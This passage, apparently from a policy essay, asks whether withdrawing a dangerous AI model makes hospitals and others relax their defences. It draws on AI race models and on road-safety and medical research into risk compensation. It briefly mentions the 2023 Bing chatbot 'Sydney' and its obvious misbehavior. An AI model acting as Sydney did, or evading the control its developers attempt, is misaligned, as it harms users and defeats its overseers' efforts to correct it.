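Gan also modeled one developer holding back alone, which is closer to a withdrawal. When one of the three almost stopped its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe fell to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had held back equally. Holding back alone therefore reduced the risk, but by only 27% as much as a common rule would have. In other versions of the model, where the prize for winning is smaller, a modest slowdown by one developer makes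 the others speed up. Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did, is also a weaker step than stopping research.

A developer that withdraws a model may also become less careful later. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose it. Players also took their opponent's last move into account. A withdrawal might therefore encourage rivals to be careful, but if it leaves the developer behind, it might also give that developer a reason to take more risks.

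### How much relaxation cancels the benefit?

For everyone outside the AI companies, the question is how far other defenses can slip before a withdrawal does no good. Let H be the harm that attackers would cause if nobody defended against them, and d the share of it that other defenses stop. The loss is then

loss = H(1 − d)

If a withdrawal removes a share x of H, and the other defenses slip from d to d′, the loss becomes H(1 − x)(1 − d′). The benefit disappears when the two losses are equal:

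d′ = 1 − (1 − d)/(1 − x)

If H is 1,000 units of harm and other defenses stop 80% of it (d = 0.80), 200 units get through. A withdrawal that removes 10% of H reduces this to 180. If d then falls to 0.778, about 200 units get through again. These figures are hypothetical.

| Share other defenses stop (d) | Share of harm the withdrawal removes (x) | Level of d that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
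| 0.80 | 10% | 0.778 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.944 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.90 |

A slight relaxation of other defenses is enough to cancel the effect of a small withdrawal, and the better defended an organization is, the smaller the drop needed. With d at 0.95, a drop of just over half a percentage point cancels a 10% withdrawal. In both of the 10% cases, the share of harm that gets through rises by about 11%.

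How long each effect lasts also matters. Suppose a withdrawal removes 10% of the harm for seven weeks, but the hospital stays less careful for a whole year. If attacks are spread evenly, the withdrawal removes only about 1.3% of the year's harm, and a drop from 0.80 to 0.797 would cancel that gain. A hospital that stopped same-day patching because of a seven-week delay, and then took a year to bring it back, could easily lose more than it gained from the withdrawal.

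However, the formula holds only if defenses work equally well against the withdrawn model and everything else. A new model might be dangerous because existing defenses can't stop it. If all 100 units removed would have got through, the withdrawal halves the loss, from 200 to 100. The other defenses are then stopping 89% of what remains, and that would have to fall to 78% to cancel the benefit. So other defenses can weaken much more before the benefit is lost if the withdrawn model could beat them than if it merely added to the number of attacks.

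### Hedlund's four factors, applied to a ban

Whether people relax depends on the circumstances. Hedlund devised the four factors for measures that people deal with directly, such as brakes and seat belt laws, but a ban on somebody else's product affects them less directly. For example, a parent in Europe who keeps family photographs private for fear of fake nudes might hear that the EU has banned the apps that make them.

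**Visibility.** People don't compensate for a change they haven't noticed. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example of better brakes, which encourage drivers to go faster, and shatterproof windscreens, which don't. The parent will almost certainly see the headline about the ban, but won't feel its effect the way a driver feels better brakes, so any reaction may fade with the news. A civil servant who finds DeepSeek blocked on an office computer is reminded of the ban with every attempt to open it.

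**Perceived effect.** The parent also has to believe that the ban makes fake pictures less likely. They could easily overestimate this effect, because "banned" sounds like "gone" even though some people still have image models on their own computers. The parent has no simple way to check how well the ban works, since they don't operate it.

**Motive.** The danger must have been stopping people from doing something they want to do. Many parents would like to share pictures with friends, for example, but those who never took precautions have none to drop. Vrolix lists a related factor from Elvik: people who changed their behavior because of a danger are more likely to change it back when the danger shrinks. This suggests that hospitals that stepped up their patching because of AI are more likely to cut back than those that never did.

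People can relax only the precautions they control. A parent decides what goes on a family account but not what the school puts on its website. A civil servant who can't get around the restrictions on an office computer can still paste a work document into a chatbot on a private phone.

Elvik also expected people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make them less severe. A ban is a preventive measure, but that may not tell us much about how people will respond to it, because the usual explanation is that preventive devices such as antilock brakes give drivers immediate feedback, and a ban gives almost none.

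Who made the decision may also matter. COSSA (2023), an American association of social science organizations, describes a study of delivery drivers who agreed to come to a complete stop at intersections more often. Managers set the target at one store, and drivers helped set it at another. Both groups met the target, but the drivers who had helped set it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Similarly, a hospital that chose to stop using a model might become more careful in other ways, while one following a government order might not. However, a study of delivery drivers is weak evidence about how hospitals would respond.

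### Reading safety into what remains

Implied safety is false reassurance about products that nobody withdrew. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises a similar worry in medicine. If search engines screened users for illness, people might take the absence of an alert as a sign that they are healthy and put off seeing a doctor. Only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, so for most people, getting no alert would be little evidence of health.

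The inference can be reasonable, depending on how many dangerous models developers or regulators catch. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous and that no safe ones are withdrawn by mistake. If 18 of the dangerous ones are caught, only 2 of the remaining 82 are dangerous, or about 2%. If just 2 are caught, 18 of the remaining 98 are dangerous, or about 18%, which is barely below the original 20%. Somebody who sees two withdrawals in the news can't tell whether most of the dangerous models have been caught or only a few.

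*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to developers choosing the risk categories, setting the thresholds and judging their own precautions. A model can pass all of a developer's tests and still carry a risk that the public would not accept. Guest and colleagues give the example of a language model whose developer stops it from advising on the use of viruses as weapons. People might relax without realizing that it would still help with other pathogens. Similarly, OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were no assurance about the hacking abilities of the models still on sale.

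### When a withdrawal works as a warning

News of a withdrawal can also make people more careful, since a costly withdrawal suggests a serious danger. A hospital then has reason to lower its estimate of the risk, because there is one fewer dangerous model, and reason to raise it, because models in general look more dangerous than it had thought.

Suppose the hospital put its yearly chance of an AI-assisted break-in at 10%. It then learns that a withdrawal has removed a tenth of the danger, but it also concludes from the news that the chance before the withdrawal was really 15%. Its new estimate is 15% × 0.9, or 13.5%, so it has good reason to take more care. For a withdrawal this small, the new estimate exceeds 10% whenever the hospital revises the earlier chance to more than about 11.1%. A minor withdrawal with an alarming explanation should therefore frighten people more often than it reassures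 them, provided they hear the explanation and believe that it applies to other models, since a fault found only in the withdrawn model would give them no reason to raise their estimate.

Alarm over a withdrawal may not last. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, serious accidents fell sharply because drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their previous levels within a year. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the same pattern in Iceland and attributes the return to people finding the roads less dangerous than they first thought. Security staff who brace for attacks after a withdrawal and see none might also decide that the danger is smaller than they thought, even if the attacks are only delayed.

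A withdrawal can also prevent an accident that would have been a stronger warning. Guest and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose obvious misbehavior in 2023 made more people aware of the problem of controlling AI without causing much harm. They suggest it may have been good that Microsoft hadn't used the available methods to make the chatbot behave better, because those methods might not have worked on stronger models and could have given people a false sense of security. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* likewise treats public awareness of risk as an influence on government action, and argues that this awareness has mattered far more since the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. If a company quietly withdraws a dangerous model, outsiders have no accident to learn from and don't find out what nearly happened.

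## Do safer cars and helmets make people take more risks?

Drivers and cyclists sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected. In most road studies, though, the added risk cancels only part of the extra safety, and in many they don't change their behavior at all. The clearest cases of added risk-taking involve drivers who can feel the protection working and gain something by driving harder.

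### Peltzman's estimate

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that yearly highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Estimates of this kind assume that people behave exactly as they did before the change, as a Science Serving Society chapter on driver behavior explains.

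Peltzman tried to drop that assumption. He fitted an equation to death rates from the years before the rules, using economic and demographic factors such as income and the share of young people, then compared its projections for later years with the actual deaths. The rules seemed to have made no difference to total deaths, because fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. There were also more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete, although he didn't blame all of it on riskier driving. Some motorists would have bought safer cars without any rules, so the rules deserved less credit than the engineers gave them. Similarly, if a developer would have delayed an AI model anyway for commercial reasons, withdrawing it achieves little even if nobody outside the company relaxes their defenses.

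This method depends entirely on the projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident records. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected the conclusions, noting that several other researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior in the same general kind of data, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

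In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He says his critics accept the basic theory and that the argument is about how large the response is in each case. He also says he never told anyone not to wear a seat belt.

### Seat belt laws

American states passed seat belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted a law with states that hadn't, which gives better evidence than a projection. Under a *primary* law, the police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a *secondary* law, they can fine a driver for it only after stopping the driver for something else.

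Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers more reckless, more people outside the car should die. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested this with data from 1983 to 1997. They found about 6% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants under primary laws, 4% fewer under secondary laws, and little sign that deaths outside the car rose. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws were associated with 5–9% fewer occupant deaths, while the effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. The benefit of primary laws grew from about 5% in the first year to almost 9% after four years or more, rather than fading as drivers got used to their belts.

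In most of their estimates, deaths outside the car did not clearly change. The main exceptions are below. The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Data | Method | Law | Rise in deaths outside the car | Chance of so strong a result if the law had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1997 | Logarithm of the death rate | Primary, with no earlier secondary law | 10% | Under 10% |
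| 1983–1997 | Weighted by state population | Upgrade from secondary to primary | 14% | Under 1% |
| 1983–2019 | Logarithm, newer estimator | Secondary | 5% | Under 10% |
| 1983–2019 | Weighted, newer estimator | Upgrade from secondary to primary | 9% | Under 5% |
| 1983–2019 | Weighted, newer estimator | Secondary | 8% | Under 10% |

Weighting by population makes California count for more than Wyoming. The newer estimator allows a law's effect to vary between states and over time.

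If deaths outside vehicles rose by 10%, the loss would be serious, but the primary laws would still have saved lives overall. Before the laws, about 480 people died inside vehicles for every 100 who died outside them. In the first row of the table, the same method gives about 5% fewer occupant deaths, which would save 25 of the 480. A 10% rise outside would add 10 deaths, offsetting 40% of that saving.

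The upgrades look worse, because in the second row deaths outside the car rose while occupant deaths hardly fell. The upgrades may therefore have caused more deaths than they prevented, but only six states had upgraded by 1997. When Anderson and colleagues added the 21 later upgrades using the same method, the rise shrank to about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and occupant deaths fell by almost 4%. The rise reappears with the newer estimator, so the question isn't settled. Anderson and colleagues also made more than 30 overlapping estimates of deaths outside the car, and a few would probably be significant at the 10% level by chance.

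Counting deaths outside the car misses some of the compensation. A belted driver who speeds, hits a tree and dies is counted as an occupant death, so the extra risk is already included in the 5–9%. To measure all of the compensation, researchers need to know how many lives belts would have saved if nobody had changed their driving.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compare estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Crash tests and studies of crash reports suggest 40–60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. They see the difference as a sign that the first two methods exaggerate the benefit, partly because those methods ignore changes in behavior. But the gap doesn't show that riskier behavior offsets 75% or more of the benefit. Some people already wore belts before the laws and others never complied,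 so a law's effect is much smaller than a belt's. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things.

Anderson and colleagues also estimated the effect of belt use itself. If that estimate held from no belt use to universal use, occupant deaths would fall by about 31%. One well-known series of crash tests found a 45% reduction, so the offset would be just under a third. This is a rough, upper-end estimate from one comparison, because people whom a law persuades to buckle up may drive differently from everyone else.

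### Brakes, race cars and warning systems

The best evidence for compensation comes from taxis in Munich. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a company that had some cabs with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. Over three years, these cabs had about as many accidents as the company's cabs of the same make without them. Observers posed as passengers without knowing which brakes a cab had. They saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes take sharper turns, keep to their lanes less accurately and get into more conflicts with other traffic.

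Taxi drivers are well placed to compensate. They brake hundreds of times a day, so they soon learn what the new brakes can do. They decide how fast to go and how close to follow, and they earn more if they reach the next fare sooner. Accidents fell later, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair bills and threatened to dismiss those with particularly bad records. Wilde recommended this sort of remedy, which changes the consequences of an accident for the driver.

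Two studies of racing support Trammell's expectation that drivers take extra risks when their cars get safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. *"Rubbin' is racin'"* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found more accidents after NASCAR required head and neck restraints. A restraint gives drivers less feedback than a brake, since they only feel it work in a crash. But they know they are wearing it, and they control the car from second to second.

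Ordinary drivers may react too, although the evidence is weaker. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars. They studied three systems that warn drivers when they leave the lane, get too close to the car ahead, or are near a pedestrian. Car models with one of these systems had roughly 11–14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without it.

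This link held only among car models whose drivers also got parking tickets, which Vertlib and colleagues used as a sign that drivers were prone to breaking rules. The systems made no clear difference for other models. That fits Hedlund's point about motive. The warnings also give constant feedback, and drivers who come to rely on them may feel safe going faster.

However, this study compares car models, so it can't show whether the same drivers sped before they had the systems. People who like driving fast may buy newer and better-equipped cars. The parking measure is also imperfect because popular models collect more tickets of every kind, although the analysis adjusts for the number of cars. Vertlib and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in airbag research, where one study found more aggressive driving in cars with airbags and a later one attributed the difference to the kind of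 people who chose those cars.

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) dealt with this problem more carefully, using records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to compare versions of the same car model that got driver assistance at different times. The luxury version of one Acura, for example, got it in 2015, the middle version got it in 2018, and the basic version never did. The systems, which include automatic emergency braking as well as warnings, cut single-vehicle accidents by 14%, multi-vehicle accidents by 11%, and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third.

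These figures already include any crashes caused by drivers who started texting because the car could brake for them. Owners of the newly equipped versions were similar to earlier owners in age, income and household size, which makes it less likely that the systems attracted safer drivers. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from people driving less.

Maheshri and colleagues couldn't tell from the Texas data how large the offset was, because they had no separate figure for the systems' benefit if drivers didn't react. That benefit could have been 15% or 30%. They also couldn't tell whether fatal accidents involving several vehicles rose or fell, since the plausible range runs from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. The Israeli and Texan findings are therefore compatible. Some drivers may speed more with driver assistance, while the systems prevent more crashes than the speeding causes.

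### Bicycle helmets

The helmet studies disagree in a different way. The striking evidence that helmets increase risk taking comes from a few experiments, while the evidence against it comes mostly from surveys and crash records. In the best-known experiment, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 adults that their eye movements would be tracked. The eye tracker was switched off and served only as a pretext for having half of the participants wear a bicycle helmet and the other half a baseball cap.

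Everyone then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. A player could bank the money at any time but lost it if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed an average of 40 times and people in caps 31 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences.

A helmet can't protect anyone from a balloon on a screen, so if the effect is real, protection against one danger can make people bolder about others, even when they don't think of it as protection. That would contradict Hedlund's point about visibility. A hospital that heard about the withdrawal of a hacking model might then become careless about something unrelated, such as what staff say about patients in public. But greater boldness isn't always a mistake. The balloon was equally likely to burst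 at any point up to 128 presses, so the most profitable plan was to stop at 64, and the helmet group came closer to that.

Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, give good reasons to doubt the result. The experimenters knew the purpose of the study and who was wearing what, and they spent time fitting and adjusting the equipment, so they could have influenced participants unintentionally. Gamble and Walker also didn't report how they found their participants. If the participants were students at the same university, some may have known about the laboratory's well-publicized helmet research and guessed the expected result. Oddly, the helmet also had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a fairly stable personality trait, than on the game.

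A street experiment in Bordeaux has a different flaw. Messiah and colleagues lent people bicycles, gave some of them free helmets and filmed them in traffic. Men wearing helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h, which the researchers called moderate risk compensation. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, point out that nobody had measured how fast the men rode before they got the helmets. A man might wear his helmet because he plans to ride fast, putting it on for a long weekend ride and leaving it at home for a slow ride to work. Men wore helmets in only 5% of the sightings, so a few unusual riders or trips could account for the difference. Fifteen of the 20 publications that cited the experiment nevertheless used it as evidence of compensation. Radun and Lajunen admit they made the same mistake in an earlier report.

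*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies, including the balloon experiment, came from Walker's laboratory. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without, for example by drinking less or breaking fewer traffic rules.

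The count of 18 to 2 overstates the case against compensation. Cautious people are more likely to buy helmets, and they might still ride a little less cautiously once they have one. A survey that compares them with bareheaded riders would miss this. Only three of the 23 studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues judged that these high-quality studies didn't support compensation either. In one of them, regular helmet users rode more slowly when they took their helmets off, while people who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed with or without one. A withdrawal is closer to giving a helmet to someone who isn't used to one, because it adds protection that people haven't had before.

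A helmet law is also roughly comparable to an official ban. When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore one rose from 25% to 77% in a year. The share who obeyed traffic rules also rose slightly. These findings come from a technical report that compares only two surveys. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left it out of their count because it wasn't peer reviewed. Some less committed cyclists may also have given up cycling rather than wear a helmet, leaving a more careful group on the road.

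### Can a laboratory measure fear?

Maheshri and Winston object to controlled experiments in road safety because nobody in them faces real injury or financial loss, and Peltzman's argument depends on people weighing those harms. They mainly criticize crash tests and closed driving courses, but the objection applies equally to the balloon game, where players risked only pretend money. Experiments like these could miss compensation that would occur on a real road, or show boldness that would disappear if somebody could get hurt.

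They also object to studies based on police crash reports, which leave out every driver who avoided a crash. The reports don't show collisions that anti-lock brakes prevented, or whether having the brakes encouraged someone to drive in a snowstorm. Eight of the 23 helmet studies used crash data, so this objection weakens part of the evidence against compensation as well as the evidence for it. Cameras inside cars don't fully solve the problem, because drivers may behave better when they know someone is watching. The Munich observers avoided that by pretending to be passengers.

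Maheshri and Winston prefer data on whole populations, like those in the seat belt and Texas studies. Such data include people who never crash, and they show how people behave in real danger. But researchers see the total effect and can rarely tell who relaxed or why. None of the population studies measured whether drivers *felt* safer, the same gap that Rojas Castro and colleagues criticized in HIV prevention research.

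Research on AI withdrawals would face the same trade-off. Security staff in an experiment wouldn't risk their jobs if a hypothetical hospital were hacked. A study of actual patching times would have real stakes, but it would have to separate the effect of the withdrawal from everything else that happened that month.

### From a seat belt to a ban

The person who wears a seat belt also drives the car, but a hospital doesn't operate an AI ban, and its staff don't see it working. Hospitals should therefore compensate less than the Munich taxi drivers, who could test their brakes at every traffic light.

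The closest parallel on the road may be an older study by Walker, the other supportive one in the helmet review. He rode a bicycle with and without a helmet and measured how much room passing drivers left him. They came closer when he wore the helmet, apparently responding to someone else's protection. A hospital's security staff are in a similar position, because patients bear much of the harm if records leak. But the study is thin evidence for a claim about hospitals. Walker knew his own hypothesis, and Radun and Lajunen suggest that he could have influenced drivers through small head movements. In a later reanalysis, the difference disappeared when researchers looked only at whether drivers had left at least a meter.

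Sweden's switch to driving on the right was another change outside individual drivers' control, and it may have kept them careful for longer than the year Vrolix reports. According to the blog post *Stronger road safety laws kill more pedestrians*, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks, and deaths took two years to fully return to their old level. Swedish drivers had to follow the new rule on every trip, whereas most people will hear about a withdrawn model only once or twice.

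Road evidence suggests that people don't generally become careless enough to cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. But we can't apply a percentage from road studies to AI, partly because the same carelessness cancels a larger share of the benefit when the protection is small. Suppose people become careless enough to raise their risk by 10%, about as much as in the first row of the seat belt table. If a seat belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, the wearer's risk is still about 40% lower than before. If withdrawing a model removes 10% of the harm a hospital suffers from attacks, the same carelessness leaves that harm only 1% lower.

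## Do vaccines, pills, masks and screening tests make people drop other precautions?

Most people who get a vaccine, pill, mask or screening test don't drop their other precautions, and those who do rarely give up enough to cancel the benefit. The clearest exception is a pill that prevents HIV, because many of the men who take it use condoms less. Medical researchers can often assign protection at random, which gives them an advantage over road researchers because it keeps cautious people from being concentrated in one group. But the way they run their trials can also hide a drop in other precautions.

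### Masks and distance

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that masks would make wearers careless about keeping their distance and washing their hands. In *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers on the question and rated nine as high quality, 33 as medium and five as low. The table counts the results for three precautions, treating a result as mixed if it held only for some people, situations or definitions.

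| Precaution and type of study | Less care with masks | More care with masks | Mixed or no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance, 13 laboratory experiments | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a distance, 6 field experiments | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staying at home, 10 comparisons of places or periods with different mask rules | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Not touching one's face, 7 field and observational studies | 1 | 3 | 3 |

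The field experiments are probably a better guide than the laboratory ones to behavior in a real pandemic. People in the field experiments stood near real people who might infect them, and in all but one experiment they didn't know they were being studied. In most of the laboratory experiments, people moved a slider on a screen or met computer-generated figures in virtual reality.

One laboratory experiment, which also measured how far apart participants stood when masks weren't part of the situation, suggests another reason for the disagreement. Participants kept this usual distance from people in masks and stood farther away from people without them. If the experiment had compared only these two groups, it would look as if masks drew people closer. Contrary to the fear that masks reduce distancing, people in one of the field experiments kept more distance in areas that had received a program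 promoting masks than in areas that hadn't.

The best evidence for compensation is that people went out more under mask rules in half of the comparisons. Millest and colleagues suggest that people felt safer because they expected others to be masked. But governments often changed other rules at about the same time, and going out more isn't necessarily a mistake if the streets have become safer. More worryingly, in a survey in the review, people who took more personal precautions, including masks, also went out more, partly because they believed that one precaution could substitute for another.

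Millest and colleagues concluded that the evidence was inconsistent on whether people who wear masks take more or fewer other precautions. Study quality had no apparent connection with the results, except that all four medium-quality studies of face-touching linked masks to less of it.

### Pills that prevent HIV

PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis) is medicine that people without HIV take, usually every day, to avoid catching it. It doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so researchers can use infections such as chlamydia as a sign of whether people have stopped using condoms, without relying entirely on what people report.

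Two reviews reached different conclusions about whether taking pills to prevent HIV (PrEP) leads to riskier sex. *Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV* (O Murchu, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 randomized trials with about 25,000 participants and found no evidence of riskier behavior or more infections. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies, mostly of men who have sex with men. After these men started PrEP, their odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher. Their odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, just short of statistical significance, and 47% higher in the studies that finished in 2016 or later.

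The difference comes largely from what the participants knew. Eleven of the 15 trials gave some people a placebo. Someone who may be taking a placebo has little reason to give up condoms, and anyone who does so anyway is equally likely to be in either group. Traeger and colleagues left out such trials because risk compensation depends on people believing they are protected. The larger increase in later studies fits this explanation, since trust in the pills had grown by then.

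Their own evidence has a different weakness, because people on PrEP get frequent checkups and more tests find more infections. PROUD, a British trial, gave 544 men PrEP either immediately or after a delay. In the immediate group, 57% had a sexually transmitted infection, compared with 50% in the delayed group, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Some men did take more risks, though. In the immediate group, 21% reported receptive sex without a condom with more than ten partners, compared with 12% in the delayed group.

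PROUD also helps to show how much compensation reduced the drug's benefit. According to O Murchu and colleagues, the rate of HIV infection was 86% lower in the immediate group. These men knew they were taking a real drug, so the 86% figure already accounts for any HIV infections they caught because they had stopped using condoms. They did lose some protection against other diseases.

PrEP protects people only while they keep taking the pills, so a man who gives up condoms and then forgets his pills has neither protection. In trials where fewer than 80% of the men took the pills as directed, PrEP cut HIV infections by 45%.

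None of the studies that Traeger and colleagues reviewed found a significant rise in the share of men who had *any* sex without condoms. Condom use fell mostly among men who already used condoms inconsistently. In Seattle, for example, the share of men who never used them rose from 10% to 24% in nine months. If organizations behave similarly, those that already patch late may be the most likely to delay patches even longer after a model is withdrawn.

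People with a strong motive to drop a precaution don't always do so. Sex workers can charge more for sex without a condom, so they might stop using condoms once they take PrEP. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, tested this in Senegal by randomly choosing which women a clinic would refer for PrEP first. Women referred early were 11 percentage points *more* likely to report using a condom with each of their last three clients. But the results cover only 308 of the 500 women randomized, span eight months at most, and rely on the women's own reports. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, also found that condom use rose among people in programs there. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence*, by contrast, found less condom use among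 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic, although their number of partners stayed the same.

Part of the disagreement over PrEP is about what "risk compensation" means. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, uses the term only for behavior that completely cancels a reduction in risk, which is what risk homeostasis predicts. By that definition, men on PrEP could use condoms much less without showing any risk compensation, as long as they were still safer than before.

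Some people also feared that vaccinating teenagers against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would lead them to take more sexual risks. Kasting and colleagues (2016), in *Tempest in a teapot*, reviewed 20 studies and found none in which vaccination led to riskier sexual behavior or more infections. In one comparison, vaccinated people had about half the odds of reporting sex without a condom. That probably reflects who gets vaccinated, since the vaccine itself is unlikely to increase condom use.

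### Circumcision, counselling and partners

Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by about 60%. There is no placebo for circumcision, so the men in trials of it knew whether they had this protection. *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) combined 27 studies of 99,292 men. Circumcised men had 9% lower odds of sex without a condom and 2% higher odds of having several partners, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* (Bershteyn, Mudimu and colleagues, 2022) describes another analysis, which pooled randomized trials with studies that followed men over time and found no increase in sexual risk-taking for at least two years after the operation.

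Counselling in the circumcision trials may have offset any increase in risk-taking after the operation. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, point out that, for ethical reasons, every man received free condoms and repeated counselling about risk. Even so, circumcised men in a South African trial reported 18% more sexual contacts than the other men.

Researchers who estimated the costs of circumcision to prevent HIV assumed that men outside a trial would take 25% more risk. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of infection to 40% of its former level, and 25% more exposure raises it to 50%. The reduction in risk falls from 60% to 50%, so the extra exposure offsets about 17% of the benefit.

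The effect of counselling also seems to fade, though the evidence is weak. Gao and colleagues found that circumcised men's odds of sex without a condom were 5% lower than other men's after six months but 12% higher after two years or more, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk* (Shi, Li and Dushoff, 2017) compared national surveys from ten African countries before and after health authorities began promoting the operation, and found no risk compensation. The surveys covered people outside trials, but the national programs also provided condoms and advice. Someone who reads that a company has withdrawn an AI model gets no counselling, so people in these trials may have been more careful than people would be after a withdrawal.

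The partners of circumcised men don't attend the counselling that comes with the operation, but they may still feel safer. Bershteyn and colleagues cite studies suggesting that women who know about circumcision may see less danger, use condoms less or have more partners. In a Zambian study cited by Gao and colleagues, about 30–40% of women wrongly believed that circumcision protects a man completely.

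When circumcised men relax other precautions, their female partners are harmed more than they are. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, a circumcised man, who has 40% of his former risk per exposure, could take two and a half times as many risks before he lost the whole benefit. Circumcision doesn't directly protect his partner, so any extra exposure makes her less safe unless infections are falling around her. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009), an expert review of six mathematical models, found the same pattern across populations. The program lost little of its effect if only circumcised men and their partners took more risks, but it lost a great deal if all adults did.

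Rojas Castro and colleagues discuss community-level compensation, in which people who don't take PrEP become more optimistic because others do. They report that protection across the community still rose as more people took the pills. They call for more research on people who don't take PrEP, since studies have mostly followed users.

Most people who hear about an AI withdrawal are more like a patient's partner than the patient. For example, a hospital outside Anthropic's Mythos program might have felt safer before it had installed any fixes.

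### A clean test result

A negative screening test is the closest medical parallel to an official "all clear". It gives people reassurance from an authority but no new protection, and it can miss disease. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people who learned they had bowel cancer after a negative stool test. They had thought of the result as "an all clear" or as having "passed", and hadn't questioned it when the letter came. On reflection, some remembered that the leaflet had told them to keep watching for symptoms.

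*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* describes similar accounts from women whose breast cancer appeared after a clear mammogram, and who said they delayed seeking help partly because the result had reassured them. These accounts show how false reassurance can happen, but not how often, because the researchers spoke only to people whose cancer the test had missed or who had developed it since. Many others may have received a clear result and still gone to the doctor promptly.

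Two studies of COVID-19 testing, both described by Millest and colleagues, reached different results. Jones Ritten and colleagues surveyed students at two large American universities and found that those who took part in testing went to risky events, such as large indoor gatherings, more often. The more they believed testing protected them, the more of these events they attended. But sociable students may have wanted more tests. Ludema and colleagues ran a randomized trial of antibody tests, which detect a past infection, and found no significant change in precautions whether the result was positive or negative.

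The best long-term evidence comes from Norway. In 2001, researchers randomly assigned people aged 50 to 55 to receive either an invitation to a bowel examination with a flexible camera or no screening. Participants reported their weight, smoking, exercise and diet in questionnaires, and the researchers scored them from 0 to 4 by how many health recommendations they followed. NEJM Clinician reports that both groups had improved after three years, but the group without screening had generally improved more.

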